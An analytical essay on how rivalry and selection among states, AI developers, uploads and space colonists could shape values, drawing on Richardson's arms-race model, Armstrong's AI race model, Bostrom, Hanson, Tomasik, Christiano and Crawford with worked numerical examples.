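Suppose first that no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. Then n teams all choose the same level of safety and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is the extra risk ε multiplied by the 1/n chance that this team wins and the risk matters. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

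s = μ/(en)

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. A larger number of teams and greater enmity both reduce safety, and both matter a great deal. With μ at 1 and e at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If enmity falls by half, two teams take no risk at all, though five still have a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

The risk also rises if every team knows how skilled the others are, because the leader can then be only as careful as its lead over the second team allows. When μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster in this case is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

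Extra competitors make the race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, more teams make the race safer. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 3.0% to 1.3%, because only unskilled teams take risks and the best of five teams is rarely unskilled.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce the danger by merging, the opposite of what the variance argument recommends. But the disaster in their model is an accident that nobody wants, so the model explains recklessness rather than cruelty. They leave out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, which would come closer to wanting others to suffer.

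The model also does not require the teams to have similar aims. They may want to use the AI for completely different things, and if they dread each other's success for that reason, their differences make them all reckless.

Brian Tomasik argues in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013) that hostility would worsen the motives of the people who build powerful AI and make them less careful. Governments in conflict are more inclined to use AI as a weapon, and they may be less willing to give the enemy's values any weight when deciding what the AI should aim for. He discusses a proposal to build an AI that would do what people would want if they were more enlightened. He thinks such an AI might eventually include Chinese values even if it started with only American ones, because people's views would improve along the way, but a cruder vote among the winners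 probably would not.

This argument concerns values more directly than the others do, but ignoring an enemy's wishes shows indifference rather than cruelty. Tomasik offers his claims as plausible reasoning, without data on how hostility changes what leaders want. He does not oppose all competition, since countries also compete to improve their citizens' lives. He also suggests that a race between governments could easily be better than one among a dozen private developers, who might be unable to coordinate.

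### Acting alike and wanting the same things

By the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union each had more than 20,000 nuclear warheads, but they still wanted very different things. Only the Soviet bloc, for example, had built a wall to keep its people in.

In Richardson's model, strong reactions make conduct a poor guide to motives. When k is 0.8, two countries have nearly equal arms even if one has three times the grievance of the other. If they stopped fearing each other, so that k fell to 0, their arms levels would drift back to 3 and 1. It therefore makes sense to look at what powers do once they are safe to learn whether a rivalry has changed what they want.

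Whether competition changes the powers' final values or only their conduct matters most if technology eventually makes every power secure in its own territory. If only their conduct had changed, they would go back to acting on their original, varied values. Powers that had been harsh out of fear could relax, and any that had always wanted to hurt people would be free to do so. The variance argument would still apply, with the same limits as before. If competition had changed their final values, much less of that variety would remain.

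### How means could become ends

A government that builds harsh institutions in response to a threat may later find them hard to remove. Jervis notes that pressure from a military-industrial complex can lead a state to value arms for their own sake, which makes cooperation harder even for states that are satisfied with the status quo. Expansion can also sustain itself, because each new territory needs protecting. The British politician Arthur Balfour complained that every few years Britain had a new region to guard as a gateway to India, and that these gateways kept getting further away.

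Recruitment is more likely to produce cruelty. A secret police force that needs confessions will look for people who are willing to torture, and some of them will enjoy it. Those who enjoy it may rise if they are good at the job, and then choose the next recruits. Schmookler argues that individuals compete for power within a society much as societies compete with one another, and that the winners, such as Stalin, are rarely the people others would have chosen. Competition between societies can make this worse. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to build a superintelligence would have to be fast and secret, and that whoever controlled the result would have unprecedented power at home. A democracy could enter such a race to protect its values and end up with rulers who don't share them.

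Propaganda could make ordinary people want their enemies to suffer. A government that needs soldiers tells its people that the enemy is evil. Its leaders may not believe this, but children who hear it at school may, and some of those children will later govern. Two countries that teach their children to hate each other may both end up with rulers who think that enemies deserve torment, so their cruelty would be correlated even though their aims were opposed.

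Habit could work in a similar way. People who have done terrible things for a reason may keep defending them after the reason is gone, because stopping would mean admitting that they did something unforgivable. One of Smith's reasons to worry about arms races is that they may breed militarism.

Richardson's model can include this hardening if each country's grievance permanently rises, at the height of the race, by a tenth of its level of arms. When the rivalry ends, the countries then settle at about 4.1 and 1.9 instead of 3 and 1. Both remain harsher than they were, and the first has about twice the arms of the second rather than three times. The figure of a tenth is invented, and the outcome would be very different if the real one were close to a half rather than close to zero.

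There is reason to think it is often small. The United States and Japan fought each other with intense hatred in the Second World War, yet within a decade of its end the Americans had occupied Japan, helped rebuild it and become its ally. Institutions and schoolbooks can change, particularly after a defeat, but they may be harder to change when nobody loses and the rivalry continues. An AI system that enforced its makers' wartime aims might not change at all.

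### When rivals restrain each other

Powers that respond to each other's hostility can also respond to each other's restraint. If x and y in Richardson's equations stand for hostility, negative values can stand for friendliness, and a negative grievance for goodwill. Suppose a is 1, g₁ is 1 and g₂ is −2, so the first country is mildly hostile and the second is well disposed. If neither reacts to the other, they stay at 1 and −2. If k is 0.8, they settle at about −1.7 and −3.3, and the first country has become friendly. Strong reactions make rivals more alike in this case too, but here that is desirable because both countries end up friendlier.

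Whether rivals can begin to restrain themselves depends on what they want and what they expect each other to do. Jervis compares two games, the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, every hunter does best if they all work together to catch a stag, but a hunter who fears the others will leave will chase a rabbit instead, so distrust alone can ruin cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players are also tempted to betray each other, because each does better by doing so whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did. If they expect to keep meeting indefinitely, the prisoner's dilemma becomes more like a stag hunt, because a player who betrays the other today could lose the benefits of future cooperation.

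Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which states prefer mutual restraint and race only if they expect others to. The race would bring a risk of war and of losing control of the AI, so even the winner might regret it. They think states could avoid the race by checking each other's compliance with an agreement. This conclusion depends on their assumption that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. A power that wants to conquer the world, or to punish unbelievers, has other reasons to race.

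In *Anarchy is what states make of it*, Wendt rejects the idea that the absence of a world government forces states into power politics. He argues that states form their interests partly through how they treat each other, so a history of reassurance could change those interests. If he is right, interaction can also make states enemies, and it becomes more plausible that they come to value harsh means as ends in themselves.

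The record of arms control is mixed. Tomasik, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, quotes a 1986 review by Ted Greenwood, who found no agreement that had stopped the United States from developing a technology it wanted and was able to develop. Tomasik nevertheless counts the bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers as successes, partly because they set examples for later agreements.

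Rivals can also show restraint, such as by keeping a treaty, without becoming any kinder. They mostly bargain over what they might do to each other, which leaves out people who cannot threaten either side. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences, while the Soviet authorities were locking healthy dissidents in psychiatric hospitals. In 1975 both countries signed the Helsinki Accords, which included promises about human rights. But a state usually has much less to fear from its rival's prisons than from its missiles, so it has less reason to insist that the rival change how it runs its prisons.

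## Selection models: which values competition favours

Competition can make the world harsher even if no power changes its values. If ruthless powers grow faster than the others, they end up with most of the world's resources, just as a small savings account with a high interest rate eventually overtakes a large one with a low rate.

Suppose that decent powers grow at a rate g and ruthless ones at g + s. After t years, the ratio of ruthless to decent resources is its starting value multiplied by e^(st), which depends on the gap s but not on g. Ruthless powers that start with 10% of the world's resources have a ratio of 1 to 9. If s is 2 percentage points per year, they hold half of the world's resources after ln 9/0.02 ≈ 110 years and 90% after about 220.

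The table gives the number of years ruthless powers need to reach half the world.

| Starting share | Advantage of 2 points a year | 0.5 points | 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 110 | 440 | 2,200 |
| 1% | 230 | 920 | 4,600 |
| One in a million | 690 | 2,800 | 13,800 |

It helps surprisingly little if ruthless powers are rare at first. Those that start with a millionth of the world's resources take only about six times as long to reach a 50% share as those that start with a tenth.

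If ruthless powers hold a share p of resources, that share rises at a rate of s × p(1 − p). The term p(1 − p) is the variance of a score that is 1 for each unit of resources held by a ruthless power and 0 for every other unit. So selection is fastest where values vary most, and it would not happen if every power had the same values. In this model, variety lets the ruthless take over, whereas in the variance argument it is a protection.

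The model assumes that the advantage lasts a century, which is a long time. The Soviet economy grew faster than the US economy in the 1950s, and some Western economists expected it to overtake the US, but by the 1980s it was growing more slowly.

The advantage may also shrink as ruthless powers become common, since a swindler does better among honest people than among other swindlers. In the hawk–dove game, a standard model in biology, animals compete for something worth V. Doves share it with each other and give way to hawks, while two hawks fight until one is injured, losing C. If C is greater than V, hawks spread until they make up V/C of the population, which is 25% when C is four times V.

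### When one bad draw is enough

The variance argument relies on the average of many draws, but if the most ruthless power eventually wins, the outcome depends on the most extreme draw. If each power independently has a 10% chance of being ruthless, the chance that at least one is ruthless rises from 65% with ten powers to 99.5% with fifty.

The same thing happens if ruthlessness is a matter of degree. If it follows a bell curve, the average score of fifty powers will usually be within 0.3 standard deviations of the middle of the curve. The highest score will be about 2.2 standard deviations above it, compared with about 1.5 for the highest of ten.

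Dividing the world into more powers makes each ruthless power start smaller, but the resulting delay grows much more slowly than the number of powers. With a growth advantage of 2 percentage points a year, a single ruthless power takes 110 years to reach half the world if it starts as one of ten equal powers, and 345 years if it starts as one of a thousand.

Correlated values barely change this. With the common cause from the earlier example, the chance of at least one bad power still rises from 48% with ten powers to 95% with fifty. So if selection is strong and nothing interrupts it, a single ruler with a 10% chance of being ruthless is much safer than fifty independent powers. If selection is weak or is stopped early, the averages matter more.

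### Bostrom's two futures

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes two ways in which competition could remove everything people value without a war or any other sudden disaster. He sees no strong reason to assume either that evolution leads to such outcomes by default or that it doesn't, and he wants people who expect it to keep producing progress to be less confident.

Both futures begin with uploads, which are computer simulations of particular human brains. In the first, uploads discover that they can buy mental abilities instead of having their own. An upload can rent an arithmetic module for its accounts, another module for language, and eventually one that examines its goals and runs its life. Modules that follow a common standard work together better, so the market rewards standardisation. Uploads that insist on thinking for themselves gradually lose out to those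 that rent modules.

The result could be a society with structures more intricate and intelligent than anything that exists today, but with nobody conscious in it. Bostrom accepts that minds roughly like ours might be the most efficient way to combine abilities, but he sees no compelling reason to be confident of it.

In the second future, the workers are still conscious, but they do nothing except work. People enjoy jokes, friendship, sport and music because those tastes once helped their ancestors leave descendants. The most successful workers of the future might spend every moment on repetitive labour to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

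People today are far from maximising their number of descendants. Hardly any man donates to sperm banks as often as he can, and couples in rich countries have fewer children than they could afford. Groups that want large families can grow very fast. Women in the Hutterites, a Protestant sect, have nine children on average. But even these groups have to wait for children to grow up, and this delay has helped economic growth outpace population growth for the past two centuries.

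An upload could make an adult copy of itself almost immediately. Bostrom suggests that a population of uploads might double in days or less. If it doubled every week, one upload would become about 4.5 quadrillion in a year, while even an economy that doubled every month would grow only about 4,000-fold. Average income would therefore fall until uploads could no longer afford to copy themselves so often, and a government that guaranteed every copy an income would soon go bankrupt. Settling space wouldn't solve the problem, because the speed of light limits how fast anyone can reach new resources, while a population can grow exponentially.

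Some people alive now would presumably copy themselves as often as they could once uploaded, and their copies would soon outnumber everyone else, even if other uploads did not want to copy themselves.

Bostrom doubts that jokes and music would survive among uploads as advertisements of a healthy or capable mind, the way a peacock's tail advertises its health. Much display in nature exists to attract mates, whom uploads wouldn't need in order to reproduce, and an auditor could certify an upload's abilities using fewer resources than the upload would need to demonstrate them through song. Competitive display can also be worthless or harmful, as when gangs fight to look tough.

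Bostrom distinguishes two ways competitors could defeat the people who still enjoy life. They might take those people's resources until none of the people were left. Or they might leave them alone, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but claim nearly everything else, leaving them an ever smaller fraction of the world. He considers the second outcome a disaster too, because the resources the competitors claimed could have supported many good lives.

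Someone mainly worried about torture, though, might compare these outcomes quite differently. A civilisation without conscious minds contains no suffering. A universe in which a few happy people lived beside vast unconscious factories would be a terrible waste, but better than most of the outcomes feared by people who worry about deliberate suffering. The second future might contain a great deal of misery, but as a side effect of work, not because anybody wanted it.

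Bostrom also argues that selection would operate between powers. If one power taxed its most efficient workers to support music and friendship, less scrupulous rivals would outgrow it, so he thinks only a singleton could control the process. A power that foresaw this might reduce that support before any rival overtook it. Selection and adaptation would then be hard to tell apart, because powers would adapt to the mere prospect of selection.

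### Life near subsistence

The economist Robin Hanson expects similar competition but is less gloomy about it. On the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, he explains that factories could make emulated minds quickly enough to push wages down to near subsistence. He points out that most humans in history have lived at about that level, as do most animals.

His essay *This is the Dream Time* predicts that most of our distant descendants will live near subsistence if they are free to have as many children as they like. Income per person has been rising only because total income has grown faster than the population. If growth slowed until total income doubled only once a century, the population could keep up by growing 0.7% a year, or about two and a half children per couple. He calls the present the "dream time", when many people can believe and value more or less what they please without suffering much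 for it.

*The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) says that people with hard, competitive lives "can still find value, nobility, and happiness" in them. Many subsistence farmers have presumably thought their lives worth living. But the farmers' minds evolved where pleasure helped to guide behaviour, and designers of future workers might find that constant anxiety makes those workers produce more. They might instead find that cheerful workers are more productive, so poverty alone doesn't determine whether the workers would be anxious or cheerful.

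### The race between the stars

Hanson (1998) also models how competition might affect people who settle other stars. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* assumes that colonists have varied values and that nobody can enforce property rights over distant unclaimed stars, so the first to arrive at a star gets it. Each colony grows for a while and then launches seeds, which are craft that can found new colonies. Some seeds fail on the way.

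At the leading edge of colonisation, selection favours the fastest strategy that still lets each colony replace itself, not the one that founds the most new colonies. If a colony launches N seeds and one in A survives the journey on average, it founds N/A new colonies on average. If N/A is above one, colonists at the front could launch their seeds a little earlier. They would have fewer successors, but those successors would be further ahead. Selection therefore favours earlier launches until, on average, only one seed from each colony survives.

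Suppose that seeds travel at half the speed of light, so each ten-light-year journey takes 20 years. Patient colonists stay at each star for 100 years and found five new colonies from it. Hasty colonists stay for 60 years and found an average of 1.2. After 2,400 years, the patient colonists have advanced 200 light-years and the hasty ones 300, so the hasty colonists can choose from everything in between.

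Hanson concludes that colonists at the frontier will come to value mainly whatever keeps them there. He compares them to a wildfire that burns through easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks behind. They would spend little on luxuries and wouldn't care what happened to a star system after they left. They would treat the environment harshly, and perhaps anyone living in it, but they would have no reason to want anyone to suffer.

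They also have little reason to conquer anyone. Hanson assumes in the later work that travel between stars takes so many resources that an invader would use more to capture a settled system than it could gain. Ruthlessness towards neighbours would then bring no advantage, because the gains go to whoever reaches an empty star first.

Most of the settled universe would eventually be far behind the frontier. Hanson expects that some colonists would stay at the stars they had reached, and that the race would select only weakly against staying. These settlers' values could therefore be fairly arbitrary. Since the settlers could repel invaders indefinitely, they might keep those values for a very long time.

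The variety comes back in most of the settled universe, which is surprising for a model of such fierce competition. If one in a thousand of the settlers who stayed behind were cruel, they would be as safe from interference as everyone else.

Hanson claims only a 5% or greater chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. They would fail, for example, if a stable central government made all the colonists behave in one standard way.

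Selection could also favour peaceful civilisations. Hanson quotes the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, who argued that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves soon after inventing apocalyptic weapons, so only those that have learned mutual respect last long enough to settle the galaxy. In the arithmetic above, ruthless powers would lose their advantage of 2 points a year if they were also 2 points a year more likely to destroy themselves. But a ruthless power's weapons may destroy its peaceful neighbours too, and an aggressive civilisation could survive by being careful, without becoming peaceful. Hanson fairly criticises astronomers for relying on intuition about how societies behave, but his own conclusions depend on assumptions that nobody can check yet.

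### Concern for suffering as a handicap

*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* generalises Hanson's argument. Some values make their holders keener to seize territory, or better at it, so we should expect those values to be overrepresented among the civilisations that control the most territory. A civilisation that wants to spread for its own sake will probably settle more stars than one that worries about polluting space.

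According to the post, competition within a civilisation is likely to change values far more than competition between civilisations, because there is much more room for internal competition. But if a civilisation locks in its values early, perhaps by building an AI that enforces them, only competition with other civilisations remains.

The post also concludes that the most powerful civilisations won't care much about suffering. Suppose two groups both want to fill the stars with happy people, but only one of them minds if others suffer. That group estimates that settling space as fast as possible would cause one unit of suffering for every ten units of happiness. This ratio is its "disvalue penalty", and it gives the group a reason to slow down and take precautions. The other group has a penalty of zero, so it has no such reason.

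According to the strategy-stealing argument, agents with any final values can copy the most competitive strategy, so the humane group could expand first and act on its concerns later. But by then it would be too late to prevent suffering caused by the expansion itself, for example if settlers use suffering minds as tools or start a war with other settlers. The humane group also has more reason to fear that someone will corrupt its values before it acts on them.

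The humane could instead join the indifferent and argue for caution from the inside. They might do some good, but if caution slows the project, the people in charge may prefer colleagues who don't argue for it very hard.

This reasoning is plausible, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* calls its main claim trivially true but admits great uncertainty about its importance. One commenter on the post thinks selection between civilisations is extremely weak and selection within them fairly weak. They note that the people seeking control of advanced AI seem only somewhat grabbier than average, and that strong selection needs many different agents competing for a long time.

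Another commenter notes that if near-light-speed travel is easy, even mildly expansionist civilisations would spread almost as fast as the greediest. A civilisation expanding at 99% of the speed of light would reach 97% as much space as one expanding at 99.9% in the same time. A third suggests that AI systems with values their makers did not intend could undo much of the earlier selection, since their values might be closer to random.

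Concerns that take time or resources can also survive competition. Religious people spend a great deal of time on worship, yet in many countries they have more children than other people. A society that tolerates criticism may discover more because people are free to point out mistakes, some of which may be moral. Evolution has produced animals as different as crabs and lions under strong selection. Still, one could guess that an unknown rainforest animal puts itself and its relatives first, even if one could guess nothing else about it. Indifference to strangers may be similarly easy to predict.

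An indifferent power already does not limit its expansion to avoid causing suffering. A power that liked suffering would have another reason to expand if expansion caused suffering, but this would help it only if it otherwise lacked the motivation to expand. It would not help a civilisation that already wants every star it can reach.

### Filters before the stars

Selection may narrow the range of values long before anyone leaves their home planet. One can imagine seven contests in sequence. Some kinds of chemistry produce life sooner than others, and some planets give it longer to develop. One species comes to dominate a planet, then regions with good farmland and energy supplies outgrow the rest. Within those regions, the states that encourage science and trade get ahead, and then so do the companies that can pay for the most computing power. Finally, a few people gain influence over the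 most powerful AI systems. If each contest eliminated half of the remaining candidates, one in 128 would survive.

The survivors would probably be intelligent, wealthy, good at working in teams and fond of status. It is much harder to say whether they would be cruel. The ability to cooperate helps at nearly every stage, and a civilisation with no sympathy for the victims of war may be more likely to destroy itself before it reaches the stars. But ambition could bring manipulative people to the top in the last few rounds. The sequence is speculative, and nobody has measured how strong any of these filters is.

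The contests would act as a common cause, so two civilisations that never met could end up with similar values. The powers of our own world have already been through several of these contests together, so their values can't be fully independent draws from everything intelligent beings might want. This could be good or bad, depending on which values the contests have removed.

### What cruelty costs

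Cruelty for its own sake uses up resources. Someone has to build and guard the prisons, and the victims could have been working or trading instead. Under fierce enough competition, a power that spends heavily on making people miserable should lose to one that spends the same resources on growth.

Suppose a power invests 25% of its output and grows by 4% a year as a result. A cruel power has the same economy but diverts a fifth of its investment to tormenting people, so it grows by 3.2% a year. If cruel powers start with 10% of the world, the gap of 0.8 points reduces their share to 1% in about 300 years.

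This is reassuring only if the cruelty takes up a large share of a power's investment. A power that diverted a thousandth of its investment would grow by 3.996% a year instead of 4%, and its share would take about 60,000 years to fall from 10% to 1%. A thousandth of a star system's resources could still support more victims than the number of people who have ever lived on Earth.

A cruel ruler could also offset the expense of cruelty by giving up other luxuries. If one king spends as much on dungeons as another spends on palaces, their kingdoms grow at the same rate. Malthusian competition works against palaces, orchestras and dungeons alike because they all use resources that could go towards growth. Cruelty is therefore at no special disadvantage, and all of these luxuries can return as competition weakens. A cruel power, like a humane one, could even behave efficiently until it was secure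 and act on its values only then.

Actors who are indifferent to suffering don't need to do any such spending. Farmers who keep hens in cramped cages don't want the hens to suffer, but cages make eggs cheaper to produce, so these farmers can undercut those who don't use them. In this way, competition can cause vast suffering that nobody intends.

### When cruelty pays

Deliberately causing suffering can give a group an advantage when the suffering serves some further goal. After the Roman general Crassus defeated the slave revolt led by Spartacus in 71 BC, he crucified about 6,000 captured rebels along the road from Capua to Rome. This took more resources than killing them quickly, but it showed any slave who travelled that road what rebellion led to. The Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda forced abducted children to kill people, sometimes their own relatives, which made it harder for the children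 to go home. An employer of digital workers might use pain to make them work harder, if pain worked better than the alternatives.

In each of these cases, a ruthless power would stop being cruel once it found an equally effective method that took fewer resources. It would have no objection to treating its workers kindly if that made them more productive. Cruelty also has practical drawbacks, because frightened subjects may hide bad news from their rulers, and enemies who expect torture may refuse to surrender.

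Revenge can even make cruelty useful to hold as a final value. Once an attack is over, retaliating often leaves a power worse off and repairs none of the damage. A calculating power would be tempted not to retaliate, and its rivals would know that. A power that wants its enemies to suffer as an end in itself will retaliate anyway, so its threats are easier to believe.

Suppose a power loses 20 units when a rival attacks it and another 5 if it takes revenge. Rivals attack a forgiving power, which never takes revenge, one year in ten, and a vengeful power, which always does, one year in a hundred. The forgiving power loses 2 units a year on average and the vengeful one 0.25. Selection would favour vengefulness here, even though each act of revenge leaves the vengeful power worse off.

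I find no better route from selection to cruel final values than this one, but it has limits.

A threat works only if people can avoid the punishment by behaving well, so a power that torments people whatever they do deters nobody. Deterrence also seldom requires endless torment. Vengefulness may stop being useful if powers can make their threats believable in some other way. Bostrom suggests that advanced beings might be able to bind themselves permanently to an alliance in a way that others could verify. If they could also bind themselves to carry out threats, they wouldn't need to want revenge.

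Vengeful rulers who won the competition would still want to punish, even with nobody left to deter. If the wish for eternal punishment that Althaus and co-authors found in their survey had helped its holders win, the resulting world would be more dangerous than one run by powers that only wanted territory.

Althaus and co-authors make a similar point about the Mongols, whom a critic had cited as proof that conquerors can commit atrocities without much ideology. They argue that a pure conqueror has no intrinsic reason to inflict extreme, eternal suffering on anyone, and may be open to trade and compromise. This distinction is sensible, but it concerns only what a conqueror ultimately wants. He may still cause great suffering in getting it, as the Mongols did in the cities they destroyed.

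### Values that competition does not test

Selection acts on what powers do, so values can spread without being useful. If a ruthless power wins because it breaks treaties, its other values spread too. Biologists call a similar process hitchhiking, in which a gene spreads because it sits close to a useful one.

Suppose that 10% of the world starts under ruthless powers, which grow 2 percentage points a year faster than the rest. Cruel powers hold 30% of the ruthless part of the world and 2% of the rest, so they start with 4.8% of the whole. The table shows how that share changes if cruelty has no effect on growth, and if it lowers annual growth by half a percentage point. All these numbers are invented.

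| Years | Cruel share if cruelty costs nothing | Cruel share if it costs half a point a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 15% | 9.4% |
| 200 | 26% | 11% |
| 400 | 30% | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 30% | 0.3% |

If cruelty doesn't put a power at a disadvantage, the share of cruel powers rises to 30% and stays there, even though cruelty never helped any of them win. If ruthless powers were no more likely than others to be cruel, the share wouldn't rise at all. So a forecaster would need to know how strongly ruthlessness and cruelty are correlated, which is a question about psychology and politics that can't be answered with selection models.

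Selection models therefore give some reason to expect that ruthless and indifferent powers will gain ground where competition is long and fierce, and that they will cause suffering whenever it helps them or ignoring it does them little harm. The models give much less reason to expect every power to end up wanting suffering for its own sake. Vengefulness is the main exception, and cruelty that puts a power at almost no disadvantage could also survive for a very long time.

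The outcome also depends on when competition ends. In the last column of the table, the cruel share more than doubles, peaking at about 12% after some 180 years, before selection eventually removes nearly all of it. If technology made every power secure in its own territory at that peak, competition would stop and the cruel powers would keep their share.

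## Whether humane values can compete, and what would end the selection

A humane power can wait to act on its values until the competition is over. It could invest as much as its most selfish rival for a century, give nothing away, and start helping people once nobody could threaten it. Selection acts on what powers do, so it can't favour the selfish power if both behave the same way.

The strategy-stealing argument takes its name from games such as Hex, in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have a winning strategy. Competition between powers is less symmetrical than Hex, but a power can often copy whatever works for its rivals.

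Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, credits the argument to Carl Shulman, who wrote in 2012 that spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading. The AI researcher Paul Christiano developed it a year later. Suppose one person wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of himself. Both need stars, so if the altruist uses all available resources to make people happy now, the egoist will get the stars first. An altruist who thinks ahead will therefore gather resources as hard as the egoist does, or join with others to stop him, and create the happy people later.

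If every power reasons this way, they will come to act alike but keep their different final values. Ten independent powers that start with a tenth of the world each will still hold about a tenth each at the end, and the effective number of actors will still be ten. But bad values survive this way as well as good ones. A cruel power can also copy the best strategy, and it will end up with about a tenth of the world to use as it likes.

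History doesn't look much like this. In *The Future of Darwinism*, Tomasik (2013) reports Christiano's explanation that evolved creatures mostly pursue short-term goals. People who want to help others tend to help them now, while people who want power go after power, so the second group soon takes charge. Powers that planned rationally for the long run could avoid this.

### The patient altruist and the patient fanatic

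Christiano also thought that competition favours patience. Suppose two investors start with equal wealth and both earn 5% a year, but one spends 1% of her wealth each year and the other spends 3%. After a century, the patient investor has about seven times as much. Most selfish people want things for themselves fairly soon, so Christiano expected their influence to fade and humanity's long-term wishes, which he thought were reasonably decent, to matter more.

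Crawford (2024) replies in *Should we expect the future to be good?* that fanatics care about the long term too. In his model, altruists who care about the far future start with 1% of the population and a group of fanatics starts with 0.2%. The altruists' values spread at a rate of 1.5 and the fanatics' at 1.8, compared with 1 for everyone else. At first both groups' shares grow as the short-sighted majority's shrinks. But the altruists' share peaks at just over 20% and then falls, while the fanatics' share keeps rising.

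Crawford admits that no fanatical movement is likely to outgrow the altruists forever, but he finds it just as unlikely that altruists will always outgrow every fanatical movement. Occasional bursts of fanaticism may not be enough to win. In another version of the model, ten fanatical movements take turns spreading at a rate of 2 while the other nine spread at 0.8. Altruists with a steady rate of 1.5 can eventually outnumber them all, even though one movement is always growing faster than the altruists.

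Someone who wants evil people to suffer forever is planning further ahead than almost anybody. So if competition rewards concern for the distant future, it could reward the wish for eternal punishment along with the wish for eternal happiness. (Most of the survey respondents who chose "forever" presumably don't plan their lives around it.)

Tomasik doubts that extreme patience is much of an advantage. Corporations and wealthy people already plan carefully, and he doesn't see how caring about the world a million years from now would help anyone take power from them. Egoists who expected to live for billions of years would also care about the distant future. He expects altruism to survive as a minority value. He gives no figure, but his starting guess is that the balance between egoism and altruism will be roughly what it is among today's elites, where some powerful people are fairly altruistic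 and many are mostly self-serving. He is wary of any theoretical argument for a dramatic change in either direction.

He is more confident that powerful agents will keep doing each other favours, because cooperation helps them succeed. Compassion for animals or digital minds, which can offer nothing in return, is less likely to last. Animals and digital minds would also be among the easiest victims for a cruel power.

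### What restraint costs

A humane power cannot copy a ruthless rival exactly without doing ruthless things, such as enslaving workers or bombing cities. If it refuses, it may grow more slowly, and the share of the world it loses depends on the difference in growth rates multiplied by the length of the contest. Suppose the two powers start with half the world each, and the humane one's growth rate is lower by s. After t years, the humane power's share is 1/(1 + e^(st)).

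| Handicap per year | Share after 20 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 49.5% | 48% | 27% |
| 0.5 points | 48% | 38% | 0.7% |
| 2 points | 40% | 12% | 2 in a billion |

A handicap of 0.1 percentage points hardly matters in a contest that lasts a few decades, but over 1,000 years it reduces the humane power's share by nearly half.

If growth speeds up, a contest among digital minds could last only a few years and still be long enough for a small handicap to matter. An economy growing at 3% a year takes more than five centuries to double 24 times, while one that doubled every month would do it in two years. If restraint made the humane power's growth 5% slower than its rival's, it would be 1.2 doublings behind after the rival's 24 and would hold about 30% of the world.

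Contests between ways of running a society have rarely had time to finish in recent centuries, because technology kept changing what worked. Assadi warns that this may be temporary. If technological progress slowed or stopped, the practices that worked best at that level of technology would have time to displace the others.

Being humane can also be an advantage. Crawford suggests that altruists may have more accurate beliefs and be more willing to compromise, both of which would help them get what they want. But he thinks they are likely to hesitate before doing anything drastic, because they worry about how many people a mistake could hurt, what consequences they can't foresee, and whether they would still endorse their values after more thought. This caution seems wise, but it could let people without these doubts act first.

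Some strategies are hard for a humane power to copy, whatever it is willing to sacrifice. If it only pretends to want revenge, for example, it may not frighten anyone. Investing for 300 years would also be difficult, because a humane government would have to ignore famines and massacres it could stop, and persuade ten generations of voters to accept this. By the end, its people might have forgotten what they were saving for, or come to see growth as the goal itself.

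### Keeping values through many successors

A power that plans to save its winnings for a thousand years needs whoever controls them by then to share its values. People have never been good at ensuring this. Children disagree with their parents, and a foundation that grows by hiring staff gradually takes on the values of the people it can hire. Tomasik notes that values drift even when selection is weak. Selection plainly matters in exceptional cases, such as the Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade its members to have children.

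The strategy-stealing argument therefore has a gap. A power with particular aims must check that its successors share them, while a power that accepts almost any successor can skip the checks and expand more freely. Britain lost its American colonies, for example, but English law and the English language probably spread further than if Britain had settled only places it was sure of keeping.

Powers that hand their affairs to a series of increasingly capable AI systems would face the same problem. Suppose that two powers start with half the world each and replace their AI systems 20 times. The humane power tests each new generation thoroughly, and each round of testing leaves it 5% poorer than it would otherwise be. Its rival does no tests because it doesn't care what values its successors have. After 20 generations, the humane power has 26% of the world.

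If the humane power also stopped testing, it would keep its half of the world's resources. But if a tenth of the resources still under humane control then passed to systems with other values in each generation, humane values would control only 6% of the world's resources after 20 generations. Lighter testing might do better than either policy, but humane values would still lose ground unless the tests were perfect and took no time or resources.

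This is a serious problem for the strategy-stealing argument, but it doesn't favour cruelty. A power that wants the wicked to suffer forever needs successors who will keep wanting that, so it has to test them as carefully as the humane power does. The advantage goes to powers that care little about what comes after them. Their successors could have almost any values. Most such values would not involve torturing anyone, but many would involve indifference to suffering.

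Advanced AI might make it much easier to preserve values. Assadi points out that AI systems need not age or die, and that a system could perhaps be reset to an earlier state if its goals drift. Bostrom thinks digital minds could prevent nearly all copying errors but might still change unpredictably as they learned or gained new abilities. He suggests that an upload could copy itself before an upgrade and give the copy authority to reverse the change. Such precautions would have to be quick, or powers that skipped them would still get ahead.

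### Changing what competition rewards

Bostrom doesn't think humanity could keep highly competitive people from ever appearing, so he proposes changing which traits bring success. If uploads that outsourced most of their thinking were outcompeting those that kept human-like minds, a government could tax the first kind and subsidise the second. He prefers a tax to a ban because uploads could then still rent outside help for the tasks where it was most useful.

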